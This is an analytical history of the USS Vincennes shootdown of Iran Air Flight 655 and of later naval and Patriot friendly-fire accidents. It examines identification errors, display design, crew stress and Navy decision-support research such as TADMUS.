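At 6:47 the *Vincennes*'s radar picked up the Airbus over the runway, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Its transponder sent a civilian code, 6760, throughout. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure in his account, *The Fog of War*.

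At 6:49 the ship sent its first warning, to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 4,000 feet, on the military distress frequency. A minute later it sent one on the international distress frequency, the only one of the two that an airliner could hear. The crew could not easily call air traffic control instead, because the ship's only radio for civilian frequencies could take an hour to retune.

Around 6:50 the identification supervisor saw a military transponder reply, Mode II with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to the room. The computer's file on the track contained no such reply. Several sailors also believed that the ship's signals intelligence space had reported an F-14, but the people there denied it. An officer then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large display. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun,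 and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment from the desks.

At 6:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the force air warfare coordinator called the headquarters of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the joint task force. The coordinator reported an Iranian F-14, said that the *Vincennes* meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether Less concurred. The admiral agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His flagship's data link was not working, so he could not check the report, and his approval brought no new evidence to the decision.

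At about this time one officer saw that the track was slowly climbing and told Rogers and the coordinator "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged the remark. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

At 6:52 the aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held his fire, in part because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. Instead, the crew aimed fire control radar at the aircraft as a warning, which a fighter pilot would be likely to notice. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a beam, so the crew could not tell from the lack of a response whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

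At 6:53 the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the exchange of tracks with other ships, began calling out the target's range and altitude whenever the voice circuit was free. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the figures reaching Rogers were correct until about 6:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. After that, Rogers heard that it was descending and speeding up, but the tapes show it climbing past 11,000 feet at a nearly constant 380 knots.

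Rogers turned the firing key at 6:54:05. Two missiles left the ship at 6:54:22 and struck the Airbus 21 seconds later, at an altitude of 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship. All 290 people aboard died. Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

### Which setting, and whose decision

The released version of the Fogarty report does not name the Aegis setting in use. It lists rules that were active that morning for interrogating transponders, labeling tracks, alerting operators, dropping old tracks and running the radar. The visible parts of the list include no rule for firing weapons, but censors cut other parts.

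The record of button presses shows that people made the decision. From 6:52, the missile systems supervisor repeatedly asked the computer to assign a guidance radar to the target, a request the ship's air warfare coordinator had to authorize. The coordinator pressed "assign" and "engage" but kept getting a message to select a weapon first. After Rogers turned the key, the supervisor asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud.

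Auto-Special would have required none of this, so the ship was not using that setting against this track. The repeated demand to select a weapon suggests the crew was working near the manual end of the scale, but the record does not rule out Semi-Auto or Auto SM. Whichever setting it was, several people were in the loop, including the admiral, and each relied on what someone else had said.

### Where the F-14 came from

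The investigators found a convincing explanation for the false military reply. The identification supervisor's transponder display picked up replies from a set distance. When he selected the airliner as it took off, that distance matched the airport's. The setting had to be changed by hand to follow the airliner toward the ship, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Any military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied during that time, and its reply would have looked like the airliner's on the display.

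An aircraft on the ground 47 miles away would normally be below the ship's horizon, but that morning the air near the sea formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves and carries them past the horizon. The explanation therefore depends on unusual atmospheric conditions as well as a badly designed control, and the weather data and the tapes support both.

Crowe argued that the mistake made no difference, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft the same way. This is hard to accept, because Less's staff listed the F-14 identification first among their reasons for concurring, and the crew's radio warnings on the military frequency changed from addressing an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to an "Iranian F-14". If the crew had still considered the aircraft unidentified and had half a minute to spare, they might have tried to identify it.

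### The track numbers

The investigators could not explain the reports of descent nearly so well. Rogers later offered an explanation of his own, which Dotterway set out after interviewing him. It goes as follows:

1. Each ship on the shared data link has its own block of track numbers. The *Vincennes* gave the airliner the number 4474.
2. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and reported it as 4131, a number from outside its own block.
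3. Aegis worked out that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept 4131, and released 4474 for use elsewhere. It did not alert anyone to the change.
4. Over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast, the destroyer *Spruance* had by coincidence given 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet. When the British destroyer *Manchester* joined the data link, it brought that track with it.
5. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. A sailor typed in the four digits instead of selecting the symbol on the screen.
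6. The console displayed the A-6, which was descending from about 12,000 feet at about 450 knots, and the crew took this to be the aircraft coming toward them.

The tapes confirm much of this. The airliner's track number did change, and the *Manchester* did transmit a track numbered 4474 from the Gulf of Oman at 6:51. At 6:52 somebody at a fire control console selected 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The best evidence for the hypothesis is that two sailors later recalled the target's speed as 445 and 450 knots, close to that aircraft's speed, although the airliner never exceeded 385.

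Dotterway also calculated the correlation between recorded altitude and range. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. The coefficient was −0.293 with the five-second reading included and −0.997 without it. This shows that the reading came from a different aircraft, which was already clear from its distance of 110 miles. It does not establish whether anyone read the A-6's figures aloud to Rogers.

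The timing is also a problem for this explanation. The number 4474 dropped out of the ship's system about 40 seconds after the sailor selected it, so it was gone by about the time that, according to the investigators, Rogers began to hear of a descent. The A-6 could explain one false reading that first suggested a descent, but not a new, lower altitude for each of the last few miles. The Fogarty report's timeline does not include Rogers's question about 4474, and he had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the system.

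Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred, because the data link never carried two aircraft under the number 4131. That does not address the hypothesis that the crew kept using 4474 after it had been reassigned. Cox presents this hypothesis as established fact, which goes further than the evidence, but the hypothesis probably explains some of what the crew believed.

The investigators suggested a simpler explanation for the last half minute. The petty officer may have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his own display. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that these reports had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. Listeners would get exactly that rate if they heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet instead of miles. The petty officer also remembered the target at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.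 This evidence doesn't prove a mix-up, but a mix-up fits the reports near the end better than the A-6 does.

### The missing arrow

The aircraft was climbing the whole time, which should have made either error easy to catch, but the four large displays that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. A small readout on each console gave a selected track's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find that out, a sailor had to remember one number and compare it with a later one. The tapes recorded the airliner at 11,230 feet when it was 16 miles away and at 12,000 feet when it was 14 miles away. At the airliner's speed, a sailor comparing those readings would have had to remember the first for about 19 seconds during a gun battle.

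One of the system's engineers had anticipated this problem. For *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) interviewed Matt Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems and worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe asked for an indicator of how fast a track's altitude was changing, and recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA's managers had legitimate objections. The display had little room, more information could overload the operator, and the radar beam was too tall for the calculation to be reliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator.

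Jaffe's account calls for some caution because he was recalling an argument from nearly half a century earlier, after an accident that seemed to prove him right. But Crowe reached much the same view in 1988, when he visited a mock-up of the system and recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. Jaffe blamed the process more than the managers. RCA sent the Navy a written specification, and Navy officers who had not operated such systems themselves came back for one meeting of a few hours.

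### Stress, displays and the captain

Fogarty asked a Navy medical team to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. The team attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they already believe. Once the petty officer was sure that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he would expect it to dive and would perceive a dive.

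The order of events supports this, because the F-14 label came before most of the reports of descent. The behavior of the force air warfare coordinator also supports it. He passed the reports to Rogers without checking the readout on the console in front of him, and said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them". But the numbers that the crew spoke aloud fit the theory less well. Recordings of the ship's radio warnings survive and can be compared with the tapes and the crew's memories.

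| Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude in the ship's radio warnings | Altitudes crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,800 |
| 29 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 9,000 | 10,300 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 to 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | None given | 7,700 to 11,000 |
| 10 | 12,950 | None given | 7,800 to 10,000 |

The *Vincennes* correctly broadcast the airliner's increasing altitude in its own warnings, but nobody put the figures together to recognize the climb. The altitudes that crew members later recalled are too high at the start and too low at the end, which suggests that many of these memories formed afterwards. One supervisor recalled the target at 7,800 feet and 6 miles. The investigators matched that to the wreckage, which fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit.

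Ding thinks information overload and poor displays explain the accident better than collective bias does. The table fits that view, as do the transponder control that stayed pointed at the airport and the unannounced change of track number. The internal voice circuit was also so crowded that the crew had to switch between two channels. Ding adds that the tests of Aegis before the accident were too easy. Congress's auditors found that crews could often predict when and from which direction a test attack would come.

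Bad displays do not explain everything, however. A sailor needed two readings to see that an aircraft was climbing, but one glance at the readout would have shown the coordinator an altitude near 12,000 feet when others were telling him the aircraft was low and diving. Crist thought this failure inexcusable and described it at length. Stress probably explains why the coordinator didn't check the readout, though he had to check it only because of how the displays were designed. I see no conflict between the two explanations, and choosing between them matters mainly for deciding whether to retrain the crew or rebuild the console.

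Neither explanation accounts for why the crew was so short of time and attention. Rogers's own choices were part of the reason. Cox writes that he had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role. That morning he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station toward the strait, and the squadron commander countermanded the move. When the helicopter reported fire, Rogers turned back toward the gunboats and crossed into Iranian waters. Less did not know this when he gave permission to shoot. Cox thinks the burst of fire near the helicopter was probably a warning.

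Rogers had also rearranged his team. He put his most trusted air defense officer in the force coordinator's seat and also had that officer handle radio communication with headquarters. The ship's own air warfare coordinator, who might have checked the reports, had learned the position only through on-the-job training and worked mostly as a console operator. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on others for information about the aircraft.

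The Department of Defense cleared Rogers. Fogarty found that he had acted prudently on the information he had, and Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Rogers did show restraint by holding fire after the aircraft came within 20 miles. But a finding that he decided reasonably in the last four minutes leaves open whether he should have been in that position at all. His choices cannot explain the false transponder reply or the reports of a dive, though they help explain why nobody had the attention to spare to correct those errors.

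### The view from the Sides

Commander David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and did not think it dangerous. According to Cox, Carlson had it warned by radio and illuminated with missile radar, but it did not react. He also saw a steady climb and no sign of an F-14's radar, and concluded it was an airliner. The crew of the *Vincennes* had nearly the same evidence but took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility.

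The Fogarty report gives a slightly different version. An officer of the *Sides* whose name is redacted, evidently Carlson, recalled judging the aircraft to be no threat for reasons that included its path relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason would apply even to a fighter, so he may have doubted that the aircraft was dangerous without being sure what it was. Two other sailors on the *Sides* thought it was a regular passenger flight, and one said that they had told their TAO, who did not remember being told.

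Carlson had an easier job because the aircraft was crossing his path instead of heading for him, and his ship was not in a gun battle. But the crew of a frigate with much simpler equipment reached a better judgment than the crew of the Navy's most advanced cruiser, which suggests that the information needed to avoid the shootdown was not especially hard to get.

The captain of the *Sides* did not pass his judgment on, because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he did. Rogers had taken tactical control of the *Sides* only minutes earlier. The cruiser's crew could not tell whether the captain agreed with them or disagreed and kept quiet.

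### Would a rule have fired?

Scharre's claim that well-made automatic rules would not have shot down the airliner has some support in the official record. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he "might not have engaged". The computer had the civilian code, the steady climb and the correct speed. It had no record of a military reply, and the ship's heeling did not affect it. A rule limited to sea-skimming missiles would never have applied to the Airbus. The *Stark* case also supports automatic rules, since a Phalanx in automatic mode would at least have had a chance of stopping the missiles.

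But Rogers was worried about aircraft, which are much harder to write a rule against. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and the Airbus was flying at about 380. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed the airways. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack. Under the standing instruction, the airliner was already an assumed enemy, and a rule that tested identity would have counted this against it. Conditions broad enough to cover the attack Rogers feared would probably have covered Flight 655 as well.

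That morning, the crew of the *Vincennes* told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. That rule has the form of a doctrine statement, and a computer carrying it out would have fired about a minute and a half before the crew did. Rogers waited past 20 miles because he wanted more evidence. A defender of Scharre's claim could fairly answer that the rule was bad and that a review board with months to think would have written a better one. But the captain proposed it and the admiral accepted it, so two experienced officers thought it good enough at the time.

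The ship's alert rules are another reason for caution. One was supposed to notify an operator of inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew straight through that range toward the ship, but according to the tapes, no target triggered any of the alert rules during the engagement. Either the published summary leaves out a condition that the airliner did not meet, or a rule far simpler than any rule for firing did not work as intended.

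## What the Navy changed after the Vincennes, 1988–2003

The Navy's main scientific response to the *Vincennes* shootdown was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that the Office of Naval Research sponsored through the 1990s. The program aimed to find out how stress affects decisions in a CIC and what could limit the harm. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) also cites the *Stark* as a reason for the program. The researchers therefore had to make officers less likely to shoot down an airliner without making them slower to recognize an attack.

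Hutchins and colleagues thought existing combat systems suited all-out war better than operations close to a coast, where much of the evidence about an aircraft fits more than one explanation. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. An officer with complete information would weigh about twelve variables like altitude, and two or three of them are rarely enough to determine whether an aircraft is a threat.

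The TADMUS program first tested experienced officers in a simulated CIC with their existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors they made. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached one track's past behavior to another. Some kept their first judgment of a track through the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

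These officers made several of the same mistakes as the *Vincennes* crew, even though nobody was shooting at them. The researchers had deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous, so the tests can't show how common such errors are at sea. But the results are evidence against the idea that the *Vincennes* simply had a bad crew.

### How officers decide

The Navy also wanted to know how officers made these decisions on real ships. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions in them. The best-known analysis of this work is by Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*. One of its authors, the psychologist Gary Klein, summarized the counts a year later:

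| Question facing the officer | How the officer answered it | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? (103 cases) | Matched features of the situation to a familiar pattern | 87% |
| | Built a story to explain the evidence | 12% |
| What should we do? (78 cases) | Adopted an action without deliberately evaluating it | 78% |
| | Imagined how the action would turn out | 18% |
| | Compared the merits of several actions | 4% |

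By these figures, officers weighed one option against another in about three of 78 decisions. They spent most of their effort working out what they were looking at, and the response usually followed from that. The counts depend on what officers remembered and could explain afterwards, so they may miss comparisons that officers made quickly and forgot.

Deciding by recognition can work very well. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) supports this with an experiment in which 16 chess players each looked at four positions and named the first move that came to mind. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing. The players named 41 good moves in 64 attempts, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Klein also cites a study in which Navy officers performed worse after being trained to review all the evidence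 systematically before deciding.

However, the chess result gives only limited support for trusting an officer's first impression of a track, because a chess player soon finds out whether a move was bad, whereas an officer who warns off an unknown aircraft may never learn what its pilot intended. The officer may therefore gain years of experience without much correction.

Officers tended to build stories when no familiar pattern fitted. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes an aircraft that appeared close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew toward it, ignored a radio warning and then began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack but could not see why an attacker would circle, or why its radar was silent. His best explanation was that the radar had broken. The captain thought it was a friendly aircraft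 with a broken radio, trying to fly the triangle that identified a returning aircraft and "doing a spectacularly lousy job" of it. Both stories assumed broken equipment, but the captain's assumed more plausible behavior by the pilot. The captain was right, and had kept the ship's weapons ready in case he was wrong.

A determined officer can make almost any evidence fit a story. Cohen and colleagues compare this to stretching a spring. Each awkward fact the officer explains away adds tension, and eventually the spring should snap back, meaning the officer abandons the story. The officer can notice this tension only by keeping count of the facts that do not fit.

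If an officer recognizes an attack from two or three features, a display that emphasizes those features will make a wrong first impression feel more certain. The display also needs to show the features that do not fit an attack, and to show them automatically, because an officer who is already sure has little reason to request them.

### A display that argues against its user

The TADMUS display was a prototype for the captain and the tactical action officer. Its designers wanted it to present information the ship already had and leave as much of the decision-making as possible to the officers. The 1996 version filled two touch screens. A map showed the tracks, and a row of buttons along the bottom listed the most urgent ones. For a selected track, the display plotted altitude against distance and replayed the aircraft's path, so the officers didn't have to remember earlier readings. It marked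 the ranges at which the aircraft and the ship could shoot at each other. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Below the altitude plot, a timeline showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had carried out.

Another panel, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current judgment of a track, along with missing information and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For Flight 655, such a panel might have listed the aircraft's course toward the ship and its failure to answer warnings as evidence that it was hostile, and its steady climb, civilian code and lack of radar emissions as evidence that it was not. It might also have shown that the computer had no record of the military reply that the F-14 label depended on.

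Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version, which lacked the built-in map, with eight expert teams centered on a captain and a TAO. Each team ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers asked at set times which tracks mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing sensor data to one another by voice. They issued about as many warnings as before and aimed fire control radar at about as many aircraft. Officers rated the prototype's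 usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

These results are better evidence that the display would have helped the *Stark* than that it would have helped the *Vincennes*. The researchers measured whether officers acted in time against real threats, but did not report how often officers wrongly fired on harmless aircraft. The claim that the display would prevent such shots rests on the officers' opinions. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the experiment can't show that listing contrary evidence changed anyone's mind.

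The officers' habits are a reason for doubt. They mostly used the panels that showed a track's data, path and planned responses at a glance, and found text-heavy panels harder to use. They valued the list of evidence when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. On the *Vincennes*, an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped more than a list of evidence, because the coordinator could have taken it in without stopping to reconsider.

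The officers also asked to be able to override the prototype's threat assessments and its ranking of tracks. The designers had intended the software to support decisions rather than automate them, but it still assessed which tracks were dangerous.

### Training officers to doubt themselves

Cohen and colleagues tried to produce the same doubt through training. They taught officers to build a story around their current judgment, test it against the evidence, evaluate the assumptions the story required, and plan for being wrong. In one exercise, the instructor told the officers that an infallible crystal ball had shown that their conclusion was false, although all the evidence for it was true. They had to explain how this was possible. The instructor then ruled out their explanation and asked for another. After about half an hour of practice, officers began looking for exceptions without the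 crystal ball.

A real incident used in the course illustrates the method. An aircraft was flying low toward an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF, but it was slow. The air warfare officer considered four explanations for how a slow aircraft could still be attacking. It might be searching for the ship by eye, but it was flying straight. It might know the ship's position from intelligence, but it was not heading directly for the ship. It might be searching by radar, but it was sending no signals. Or the pilot might mean to fire blind, which seemed unlikely. The officer held fire and aimed fire control radar at the aircraft as a warning. Flight 655 had not responded to the same warning, but this pilot immediately switched on a friendly IFF code.

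The course also taught officers to stop thinking and act at once unless delay was safe enough, a mistake would be serious, and the situation was unusual, all at the same time. The interviews suggested that experienced officers find more time than beginners do. A beginner tends to be ready to shoot once the ship is within the manual's stated range for the enemy's weapon, while an experienced officer considers the distance from which this enemy has fired before and what the pilot would have to do before firing.

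Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. At SWOS, the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, they trained 40 officers for 90 minutes and compared them with 20 who heard a lecture on problem solving. At the Naval Postgraduate School, they trained 35 officers from several services, about half of them from the Navy, in sessions spread over two weeks. That study had no untrained group, so they compared the officers' answers before and after the training. In both studies, each officer played a tactical action officer alone in a simulated scenario, which stopped three times for written questions.

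| Measure | SWOS: untrained and trained | Monterey: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found at each stop | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Possible explanations offered at each stop | 3.3 and 3.6 | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in the scenario where training had an effect | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |

The small difference in explanations at SWOS could easily be chance. Each study used two scenarios and found a gain in accuracy in only one of them. The retired officer who designed the scenarios was also the expert who set the standard for accuracy. The Monterey study had no comparison group, so some of its gain may have come from practice. Training did not make the officers less sure of themselves. At Monterey, the gap between their confidence in their preferred explanation and in the next best one grew by 20 percent, a result of borderline statistical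 significance.

The scenario stopped while officers answered questions that required them to list the evidence against a judgment. The studies therefore show that training helps officers find contrary evidence when asked, but not that they would look for it unprompted with an aircraft 20 miles away and a gun jammed.

TADMUS also included Team Dimensional Training, in which crews studied four aspects of teamwork: exchanging information, communicating clearly, supporting one another, and taking initiative. After a simulated battle, an instructor helped them recall particular moments when they had done each well or badly. The crew then ran another scenario and led most of the discussion themselves.

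Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out the plan for a last experiment in 1999. It would compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator with eight that also had the prototype display and a shortened form of the training. They admitted that getting raters to agree on a team's score had been a major challenge. Morrison and colleagues had used a version of the same scoring index, so some caution is warranted about their finding on timely defense too.

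### Three accidents of another kind

TADMUS focused on officers who misjudge a track. Three accidents in the same decade happened because people were wrong about what their own weapons or colleagues would do, although no one doubted the target's identity.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces on the coast of Kuwait fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship *Missouri* and its escorts. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy the missile. The frigate *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

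The *Missouri*'s crew was focused on the missile, and the *Jarrett*'s crew had set its gun to shoot at missiles automatically. Short public accounts of the incident do not record whether anyone on either ship had considered how the gun would respond to a neighboring ship's decoys. Automatic mode was a sensible choice, because the *Stark* had lost its last defense by leaving its Phalanx in standby. Each ship had set up its own defense correctly, but the two defenses did not work together, and testing the gun on one ship alone would not have exposed the problem.

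In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practicing with its Phalanx gun on a target towed on a long cable by an American A-6 attack jet. The gun hit the jet instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the jet was clear of the area the gun could engage. The officer evidently expected the gun to shoot at the towed target, but its computer selected targets by their radar signals and motion and had no information about which object was the intended target.

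The worst of the three was a fratricide, the shooting of one's own or allied forces. During a NATO exercise in the Aegean in October 1992, officers on the carrier *Saratoga* decided to simulate attacking opposing ships with short-range Sea Sparrow missiles. They woke the missile crew without telling all of them that it was a drill. According to the American appeals court that later heard the Turkish sailors' claims, the crew then used the command "arm and tune", which the console operators understood as an order to prepare live missiles. The supervising officers did not realize what the command meant and let the drill continue. Two missiles hit the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, killing five people, including its captain.

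The supervisors' error is a form of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which setting an automated system is in. They thought the missiles were safe, while the operators knew the missiles were armed and some believed the attack was real. Many people were already in the loop, and one more approval would not have stopped the launch if the person giving it also thought it was a drill. A keyed switch like the one on Aegis ships could have prevented the launch if someone had kept it locked throughout the exercise.

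Asking about the order might also have prevented the *Saratoga* incident. In the display experiment, teams asked about ambiguous orders somewhat more often when they used the prototype, apparently because they had become more precise about which track they meant. The difference was not statistically significant, but the habit of asking would have been valuable again in 2003, when a Patriot crew received an ambiguous order.

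### What reached the ships

Training came closest to general use. Johnston and colleagues report that a separate program adapted Team Dimensional Training for instructors aboard ship. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer course that drew on the TADMUS findings. They explain that smaller budgets, smaller crews and more overseas operations were pushing the Navy to train people at sea. Training was also easier to introduce than a new display because it did not require changes to Aegis.

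The display seems to have remained a prototype. In the 1999 experiment it still ran beside the simulator without exchanging data with it, and role players had to smooth over any differences between the two. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* later used further studies of Navy officers to draw up guidelines for a threat display. In 2013, *Application Of Cognitive Load Theory*, by Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, still described combining training with decision support as an experimental intervention.

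The altitude arrow is the clearest example of a slow reform. In 1996, some twenty years after Jaffe asked for something like it, Morrison and colleagues described the arrow as unique to their prototype. Officers using conventional systems still had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

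## The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot, the U.S. Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, does on land much of what Aegis does at sea. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. In the first case, a crew approved firing at an aircraft that its screen showed as an enemy missile. In the second, an officer gave an order meant only to prepare for a shot, but a launcher in automatic mode fired.

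### A mode built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a few soldiers follow tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps prepare a shot, but an operator must approve the launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew can destroy the missile in flight.

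John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has studied Army air defense for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for automatic mode came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard needed a person to authorize it to fight, and its computer then did nearly everything else.

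Hawley thinks that was reasonable for Safeguard, which was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. No airliners or returning fighters fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of error. A fast object descending on a Safeguard site was almost certainly a warhead, but near a Patriot battery it could be a jet coming in to land. Hawley calls such rules "brittle" in crowded lower airspace, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

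Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army initially told crews not to use it. Automatic mode stayed in the system because the Safeguard rules were available and because some Cold War battles might have required it.

Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, since operators have few ways to influence how it selects and engages targets. Scharre adds that crews could choose the mode separately for different threats, so a battery might be in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The two accounts are compatible because a crew could choose the mode for a category of target, but the designers had already decided which tracks the computer would put in that category.

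### How automatic mode became normal

Beginning in 1988, the Army gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complicated for an operator to manage step by step, so when Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and Hawley does not try to settle the question. The Army considered the system a triumph, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

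Patriot had also failed in the opposite way. *Machine Failing* describes how a battery did not intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer so long without restarting it.

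In 1992 Hawley was working on a project at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on people and automation, he told the developers of the system and its training that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. They were not persuaded, so he put the argument in a paper. An updated version was published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), *The Human Side of Automation*. It treats an operator's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control to the computer, so the central question is when to hand control over and when to take it back. It also warns that people who supervise a process instead of running it tend to lose track of the situation and lose their skills.

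After the 2003 accidents, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team read Hawley's 1992 paper and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the published version discusses the 2003 war and so differs from the original. But Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) shows that he was working on the subject long before the accidents. He claims only that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, and admits they are bad at predicting when or how often those errors will occur.

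### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot, Kevin Main, had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and the navigator, Dave Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the most careful public account, summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

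The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The designers had based its criteria on the many such missiles available around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and an aircraft starting its descent could meet them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

The crew interrogated the track by IFF and got no answer. Coalition aircraft used more than one kind of IFF, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler Mode 1. The battery could interrogate Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had passed a Mode 4 ground check before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit.

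Scharre's version differs from the board's on two points. He says the airmen may have switched the IFF off over Iraq and forgotten to turn it back on, a possibility the board considered and rejected. He also writes that the battery could not have read a working signal because it lacked the codes. That was true of Mode 1, but the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot.

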